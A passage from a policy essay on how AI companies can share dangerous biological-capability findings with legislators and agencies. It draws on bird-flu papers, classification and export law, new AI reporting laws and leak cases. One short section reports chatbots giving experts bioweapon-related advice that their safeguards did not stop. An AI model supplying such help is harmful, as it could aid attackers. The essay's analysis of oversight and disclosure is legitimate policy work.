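That dispute is now mostly over, because later studies included the comparison. A participant in another discussion from the time, *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, noted that RAND and Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, were already writing up the trial he described to senators that December. A laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared novices who had an OpenAI model and the internet with novices who had only the internet, but it was too small to give a statistically significant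 result. The much larger studies by Hong and Zhang followed.

The results partly support both sides. Zhang's results pass the essay's first test because AI helped people much more than the internet alone did. Hong's results fit the sceptics' suspicion that information is not the main obstacle, although the recount of the notebooks weakens that reading. The complaint that outsiders can't see the data still applies to many of the developers' judgements.

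### A toxin that few people could check

Withholding evidence can also make a mistake harder to correct, as happened after scientists withheld the genetic sequence of a botulinum toxin in 2013. They had found the toxin in a sick infant. Existing antitoxins did not work against it in their tests on mice, so they called it type H, the first new type in four decades.

Other scientists soon questioned the new label. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a review of the field, reports that an analysis of the gene showed the toxin was a hybrid of known types. A second study found that existing antitoxins did neutralise it, and scientists renamed it. Scientists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the new name in *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA* (Pellett, Tepp and colleagues, 2016), more than two years after the first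 report.

However, the review adds that the antitoxins neutralised this toxin much less efficiently than they neutralise the standard toxins. A later laboratory study, *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, also concluded that the toxin's true identity had significant implications for existing countermeasures. An official who heard in 2013 that there was no antidote might have paid for a new one unnecessarily, and one who later heard only that the old antidote worked might not have asked whether the country had enough of it.

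The original mistake came from a laboratory test, not from secrecy. But the missing sequence would have shown other scientists that the toxin closely resembled types for which antitoxins existed. They could correct the claim only once they had the gene and the toxin to study. One case can't show how often this happens, and uncorrected mistakes don't appear in the record.

A mistake about an unreleased AI model might never be corrected, because the developer may replace the model before anyone outside the company repeats the test.

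### Substitutes for full disclosure

A committee could send a staff member with a security clearance to read the full evidence. She could check how many people took part, what the comparison group used, and whether the summary matched the underlying report. In the Hong trial, those checks would be enough to catch a witness who presented "no significant effect" as proof of safety. But she couldn't judge whether the task resembled a real obstacle unless she knew the biology. A clearance gives access to government secrets, not a company's files, so the committee would also need the company's consent or a subpoena. She might be able to tell the committee that the evidence was weak but not be free to explain why in public.

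Lawmakers could learn more from independent reviewers with full access, who could read the task and the marking scheme, inspect the transcripts, repeat the statistics, and then publish their conclusions without the dangerous details. Rodriguez and colleagues show how useful this can be, because the records they examined changed the likely explanation for the results of the most important laboratory trial in the field.

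An advisory board is a weaker safeguard. Hong and colleagues had a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts, which assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Such a board does not necessarily check whether the results are correct. Two of the trial's funders, including the AI companies' own Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board, though Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

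A legislator can check who the reviewers were, who paid them, what they were allowed to see and whether any of them disagreed, but she still has to trust their reading of the secret parts. Suppose one company report in five contains a serious mistake, and reviewers catch 70% of the mistakes without rejecting any sound reports. About 7% of the approved reports would then be wrong, compared with 20% without review. If the reviewers shared the company's assumptions and caught only 10% of the mistakes, about 18% of the approved reports would be wrong. A committee could guard against shared assumptions by letting a known sceptic choose one of the reviewers.

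The verdict should also go beyond approval and give the size of the effect, the range of uncertainty, the comparison tool and the kind of user. A committee could then see whether a finding about trained biologists was being used to justify a rule about amateurs. A lawmaker who wants to stop a particular model from going on sale badly needs such a review, though one voting on DNA screening may not.

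Live demonstrations are the most persuasive substitute for the restricted evidence, but they prove the least. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report in which experts described alarming conversations with chatbots. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one chatbot had answered questions "that I hadn't thought to ask it". The AI companies responded that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

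A legislator who watches such a conversation can confirm that the model answers and that its safeguards don't stop it, but she can't tell whether the answer is correct or whether a search engine would have found it. Joe Torres, a co-author of the Hong trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models often quickly gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Someone with no training in biology would find those answers as impressive as correct ones.

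Organisers could make a demonstration more informative by giving the same harmless question to the AI model and to a person with a search engine. An independent biologist could then mark both answers without knowing which was which. This would let lawmakers see whether the model added anything, although they would learn little about its other abilities from one question. Letting lawmakers choose among several questions would also help, because organisers who pick only one can pick the one the model answers best or worst.

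A second government could also audit the finding. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos before its launch, so such arrangements are possible. A foreign audit is most useful when a legislator suspects that her own government wants to exaggerate a danger, or to play it down to help its companies. She would learn whether a body with different interests had reached the same conclusion.

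Two governments that use the same questions, or rely on the same summary from the company, can easily make the same mistake. It would be better for the second government to design its own harmless task and test the model independently. The company's task would then never have to be sent abroad, and agreement between the two results would be stronger evidence. But the foreign testers would not have to answer a congressional committee's questions, so the committee would still need someone in its own country who could explain any disagreement.

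## What control remains once a government holds the information

Tiered disclosure works only if each recipient can keep the details it receives confidential. Atanda and colleagues report, without an example, that one of RAND's experts thought this very difficult once a government has the information, even on a need-to-know basis. The best-documented attempt at selective sharing in biology failed instead because American officials never managed to set up the system.

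### The bird flu papers of 2011

Two NIH-funded groups of scientists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found that a bird flu virus could become transmissible through the air between mammals. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The results could therefore help health officials watch for a pandemic or help someone start one. Gottron and Shea (2013) write in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for Congress, that NIH did not know the results were dual use until the scientists had submitted their papers to journals. Lewis and colleagues write that Fouchier also presented his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

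In October 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that advises the US health department, reviewed both papers. It unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members explained their reasons in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), and called this "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences".

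On 20 December the department passed the advice to the scientists and the journals. It also announced that the government was working on a way to give the details securely to people with a legitimate need for them. The department could not force the journals to comply, and Gottron and Shea note that it had once tried and failed to dissuade another journal from publishing a paper. This time both journals delayed publication while the debate went on, and both research teams reluctantly accepted the plan.

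### Why the need-to-know system never appeared

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and shortened papers under strict security, then discussed who would run the system, who would qualify for access, and how the details could reach laboratories around the world without spreading further. They found no practical answer that could take effect quickly.

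The group also pointed out that the scientists had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable reader could infer what the shortened papers omitted. This objection is weaker than it looks, because secrecy most hinders less skilled attackers, who might never have filled the gaps.

Restricting the results also threatened an international arrangement. Under a framework that WHO members adopted in 2011, countries provide samples of dangerous flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of research on them. Gottron and Shea explain that some countries might have seen the restriction as a breach and become less willing to send samples. Fewer samples could have made it harder to detect a natural pandemic early.

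The plan also ran into export controls, which limit the transfer abroad of technology that could help make weapons. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, explains that basic research is normally exempt, but only if scientists share it openly. When the two teams agreed to limit access, they lost the exemption, so they needed a licence to show a few trusted foreigners details that they could have published without one. The advisory board later needed special licences from the American and Dutch governments before foreign experts could read the revised papers, and those experts received only paper copies, which they had to return.

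Gottron and Shea list other unsolved problems. The government would have needed a place to store the details, a way to vet scientists who asked for them years later, and a penalty for anyone who passed them on. Scientists also discuss unpublished work at seminars and conferences, so some of the information might have spread before officials decided to restrict it. The health department eventually rejected the idea as infeasible for these two papers.

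### The reversed recommendation

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. Board member Michael Imperiale told NPR that officials had said "it wouldn't be possible to have a sharing system for only some people". That seemed to leave the board to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

NSABB's members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. According to the board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term. They also thought the data might help health officials track the virus, and feared that withholding it would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters believed Fouchier's paper would immediately and directly help someone misuse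 the research. They doubted that health officials could use the data soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a dangerous new strain in time.

The missing middle option was only one reason for the reversal. The board had also seen revised papers and unpublished data on the spread of the disease, and had heard a classified briefing. A witness told a Senate hearing that the briefing had helped persuade the majority, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's summary of a Science report. Nobody who missed the briefing could judge how good that secret evidence was. The vote was split, so even experts who had all received the evidence disagreed about what to publish.

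Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained to NIH about the process. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports his view that dropping the restricted option had "kicked the can down the road", because Fouchier already had another result that would raise the same problem. NIH replied that it was still trying to develop a secure way to share sensitive science. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, from the research centre Osterholm directs, adds that participants in earlier discussions had concluded that nobody could build such a system quickly, if at all.

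Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Fouchier first had to obtain a Dutch export licence, and Science published his paper on 22 June, about eight months after the board's first review. Nature's editors said they would not in future consider removing key details from a paper or limiting access to them. Science's editors supported creating an international system for sharing such details with people who need them.

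Selective sharing is possible despite this case, since IBBIS now runs such a system for Microsoft's withheld data. But Microsoft's team and IBBIS had more time, and they did not have to protect an international exchange of virus samples. The imaginary company's task would also be easier in one way, because it could begin with a handful of named recipients. But it has only weeks before its release, so it could hardly vet readers, agree on penalties and obtain export licences in time unless it had started before the trial.

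### What the American government can classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the ordinary rules for classification. An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The information must also fall into one of the order's categories, which include scientific matters related to national security and the development of weapons of mass destruction. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

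The imaginary company paid for its own trial, so the government neither owns the result nor commissioned it. Sending an agency a copy would not normally change that. The order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, but here the company originated the information. The company could therefore still publish its threat model after giving it to the agency, although other laws might apply.

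The agency could classify what it wrote about the finding. If an analyst compared the company's task with intelligence on a foreign weapons programme, her report would belong to the government and might reveal a secret source. The government could also classify the results of a test that it ran itself or that the company ran under a government contract. The voluntary testing agreements allow work in classified settings, so a company needs to know before a test begins whether the result will belong to it or to the government.

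Another exception is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret even if the applicant developed it privately. This power could apply to a new way of making or detecting a biological agent, but it would rarely apply to a capability evaluation, because companies don't usually patent measurements of what a model can do.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to these rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons until the government decides to release it. Officials have long taken this to cover even data that private citizens produce without government help, a doctrine lawyers call "born secret". In 1979 the government won a court order that temporarily stopped the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by the freelance journalist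 Howard Morland. The government dropped the case months later, after others had published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

If an AI company discovered that its model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, parts of the finding might by law be restricted data from the moment they existed. No equivalent law covers a similar finding about a pathogen. Biosecurity researchers therefore have more freedom to warn the public, but the government also has no comparable power to stop a private laboratory from publishing dangerous findings.

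### Fundamental research and export controls

In 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which set out how agencies should treat research that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. According to Gottron and Shea, it leaves the results unrestricted unless security concerns are serious enough to justify classifying them. The directive helps explain why the bird flu papers caused so much trouble. The health department wanted to limit who saw the details without classifying them, and the policy had no ordinary category for such information.

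The directive distinguishes this "fundamental research" from research that companies keep private for commercial reasons. The imaginary company's trial would probably count as private research unless the company had always intended to publish it. A university team that ran the same trial with federal money would have a better claim to the directive's protection. But the directive instructs agencies and gives scientists no right they can enforce in court.

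Lewis and colleagues note that critics consider both classification and export control inappropriate for biology. One reason is that a biological result often adds only a little to public knowledge, so officials can't easily tell which part is secret. Classification works better for the plans of a particular weapon than for a small new finding about how a virus behaves.

Export controls can cover unclassified information. The Commerce Department's list includes dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the rules also cover certain technical information for producing them. Violators risk a fine or prison. The company's headline result would almost certainly not need a licence, because a success rate contains no information about how to make anything. A detailed threat model might need one, depending on how closely it described the work.

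The rules also apply inside the United States. If the company showed controlled information to a foreign employee in its California office, this could count as a "deemed export". Gottron and Shea explain that research loses its exemption when a funder can review and restrict it before publication for security reasons. Under the present regulations, researchers who accept national-security limits on publication still cannot claim that their work is fundamental research. A company that promises an agency not to publish certain details may therefore find it harder to discuss them with its own staff.

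This complicates plans to have a second country audit a finding. UK AISI could be well suited to check the company's result, but sending it the full method might require a licence, even though publishing that method generally would not. The possible licence requirement is another reason to let the British testers design their own task.

The Dutch case shows that a government may go as far as trying to block publication. Fouchier told NPR in an email, according to the story on WRVO, that Science would have a First Amendment right to publish his paper once he formally submitted it, and that the Dutch government wanted to use export controls to prevent this. He and his lawyers believed that the work was exempt as basic research, but the threat of enforcement still delayed him while he waited for the government's decision.

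### Requests from the public

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, including documents a company has sent it. The agency can refuse if the records are properly classified, if another law protects them, or if they contain confidential commercial information. Other exemptions, which would be important for the suspicious accounts, protect personal privacy and some law-enforcement records.

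The commercial exemption is the most useful for an unclassified AI finding. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A company should therefore ask for a written promise before it sends anything. If it has already described the task at a conference, it can no longer claim that it normally keeps the task private.

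A university or non-profit that found the same danger could have more difficulty keeping its information confidential, because it would have to show that the information was commercial and might have no product to protect. Classification would solve this problem only if the government had a lawful claim to the information, and the act has no exemption for ordinary public-health sensitivity.

These exemptions apply to requests from the public. The act states explicitly that it does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. An agency may resist a committee's request on other grounds, but legislators could still receive a threat model that the agency has promised to keep out of public records.

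### Members of Congress and their staff

Members of Congress can receive classified information without a security clearance because they are elected. In practice, the executive branch decides what to show to whom, and it often limits the most sensitive matters to party leaders and the intelligence committees. House members must swear not to disclose classified information without authorization. Congressional staff do need clearances, which require a background investigation and a signed nondisclosure agreement.

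Members of Congress also have unusual protection if they reveal secrets. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause bars anyone from questioning them "in any other Place" about what they say in either chamber, so prosecutors can't charge a senator for reading a secret aloud during official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers into the record of a subcommittee. The Supreme Court later ruled that the clause protected him and the aide who helped him with that work, but not the private publication of the papers as a book.

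An aide or member who gave the same document to a reporter would have no such protection and could face prosecution, because talking to the press is not a legislative act. The House or Senate can punish or even expel its own members for disclosing secrets in session, but only if enough of their colleagues vote to do so.

The difference matters less when the company sends its finding straight to a committee. The material is then not classified, so neither the House oath nor an aide's clearance agreement covers it. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so journalists can't use that law to demand the document. The committee can still choose to publish it. The chair might promise the company confidentiality, but the company would then depend mostly on the committee's rules and each reader's good judgement.

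The main message of the closed session for House members in April reached the press the same day. A leaked marking scheme would do far more harm, which is a strong reason to give legislators the result, its uncertainty and the judgement of independent reviewers, but not the task or the threat model.

### What the new AI laws keep confidential

Laws that require AI companies to report dangers also need rules for handling the reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons, when they release a new frontier model. A developer may remove details to protect public safety, national security or trade secrets, but it must describe the kind of information removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

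SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Developers also send the office regular summaries of risks from models they use internally, which only staff who need them may see. The public can't obtain the reports under the state's records law. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the danger of doing so. From 2027 it will publish an anonymized summary every year.

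The imaginary company's trial would probably not count as a critical safety incident, because no catastrophe has happened. The suspicious accounts probably wouldn't either. If SB 53 applied to the company, it would have to publish a summary of its assessment when it released the model. The law therefore gives the strongest confidentiality to reports the company may never have to make, and leaves the company to decide which details of this finding to remove from the summary.

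New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers revised it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish an annual report. Financial regulators have long kept companies' secrets, but they have much less reason to know which line of a biology report could help an attacker. The office will therefore need outside experts or cautious rules about who can open which reports.

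The European Union asks for more information before an incident occurs. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign it send the AI Office a report on each new model, including the results of its risk tests and samples of the tests' inputs and outputs. They publish a shortened version if the public needs it to assess or reduce the risk.

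The AI Act obliges the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and security interests in the information they receive. But the AI Office may share incident reports with national authorities where appropriate, and it can appoint independent experts to examine a model. Each extra reader could find a mistake, but could also accidentally disclose sensitive information. A company should ask the AI Office how it may submit the most dangerous examples. For instance, officials could inspect them on the company's premises without keeping a copy.

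The three laws mainly serve civilian regulators, and none gives a legislature an automatic right to the most sensitive biological details. California's officials can send incident reports to the state legislature, but the state's annual summary will include only what they consider safe to release. Legislators will often know that an incident happened but not have enough detail to judge whether the response was sensible.

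### Insiders and the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to two senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. NTI's *Between Publishing and Perishing* says the alarm helped rally Congress behind the Patriot Act, which included new criminal penalties related to dangerous biological materials.

The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters had come from. Some of Ivins's colleagues have disputed the FBI's conclusion. The case is an uncertain example of an insider attack, though investigators took the possibility seriously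 enough to search the government's own laboratories for years.

If the FBI was right, the attacker already had permission to work with the agent and the skill to use it. Background checks and need-to-know rules did not stop him, because his job required access. A few readers of an AI company's threat model could be in a similar position, especially if an agency chose them for their experience with dangerous pathogens.

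But the letters contained a physical material, whereas a reader of the company's threat model would still have to obtain an agent and do difficult laboratory work. Stealing the document would therefore be much less dangerous than stealing a finished weapon. It would also be much harder to notice, because a thief could photograph the document and leave the original in place, while a laboratory can check for missing vials by counting them.

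### The stolen hacking tools

Computer tools are closer to an AI finding because both can be copied. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of hacking tools that Microsoft and outside experts traced to the US National Security Agency. On 12 May, attackers used one of the tools, which exploited a flaw in Windows, to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers around the world and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

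Microsoft had released a patch in March, two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. The agency had reportedly known of the flaw for years by then. It had kept the flaw secret because it was useful for spying, so the people who could have fixed it did not know about it.

In the imaginary finding, the fault in the model's safeguards is most like the flaw in Windows that the National Security Agency kept using. An agency that learned of the fault might want to do the same, so the company has good reason to repair it before telling an intelligence agency how to exploit it. If people have already downloaded the model, no repair will reach every copy, and a leak could do lasting harm, as it did to the owners of unpatched computers in 2017.

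The threat model and the task are less like the stolen tools, because WannaCry could spread by itself once released, while a document about biology has no effect until someone with materials and skill acts on it. But a software update can't fix a biological weakness, so a leaked threat model might remain useful for much longer than the stolen tools, even if it gave its first reader less power than they gave the attackers.

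Two cases can't show how often governments lose secrets. Successful secrecy leaves no public record and some thefts never become known, so a list of famous failures could overstate or understate the risk. A company can more sensibly estimate how its own choices change that risk. If each official who knows the threat model had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of at least one leak over ten years would be about 39% with fifty officials and about 10% with ten. If the details needed to stay secret for only one year, the risk with fifty officials would be about 5%.

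These numbers are invented, and a single break-in could expose every copy. The example still suggests that how long information must stay secret matters as much as how many people can read it. A flaw in a model may need to stay secret only until engineers fix it, while an overlooked biological route may need to stay secret for decades. It is therefore safer to let an official read the threat model at the company's office than to email a file that will remain in government archives long after people have forgotten why it was dangerous.

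### When the discoverer can no longer speak

Governments can also restrict information too tightly. At a meeting in London in April 2012, Fouchier apologised because he could not discuss his own work in detail, even though the audience included the scientists best able to question him about it. The United States had lifted its restrictions by then, but the Dutch government had not.

Under American law, a private developer is less likely to lose control of a result that it produced alone. The risk is greater when the government supplies a secret task, pays for the work or adds intelligence to it. Suppose a company's cleared employees help an agency run such a test on the company's model and learn that the model crosses a threshold. The agency might classify the result, and the employees could then be unable to tell the company's engineers why the safeguards need to change, or its board why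 they want to postpone the release.

A leak does not necessarily free the people who ran a classified test to discuss it. Executive Order 13526 does not declassify information merely because someone has leaked it. Outsiders could then be arguing about a newspaper's account that the testers could neither confirm nor correct. The testers might also hesitate to discuss similar results from the company's own unclassified tests, in case listeners guessed what the classified one had found.

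Officials have reason to classify too much, because they may lose their jobs for releasing something dangerous but will seldom hear a complaint for withholding something harmless. In the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, Congress found that over-classification causes confusion about who may share what and hinders the flow of information to the private sector. As a result, a vaccine developer could be unaware of a biological threat it could help counter.

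The existing rules offer some protection. Officials must not classify information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, or if they have significant doubt about the need. They must also mark which parts of a document are classified. Anyone with authorised access can challenge a classification, but outsiders can't challenge one they don't know about, and an appeal may take far longer than the few weeks before a model's release.

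A company can protect its freedom to speak by finishing and dating its account before it asks an agency for secret information. It can keep that account separate from anything the agency adds, and agree with the agency in writing on which parts it may still publish. It can ask for an unclassified summary that its engineers and a congressional committee may read. The agency may refuse some of these terms, particularly if a summary would expose a source. The company would then have to decide whether the agency's help was worth losing the ability to explain its decision.
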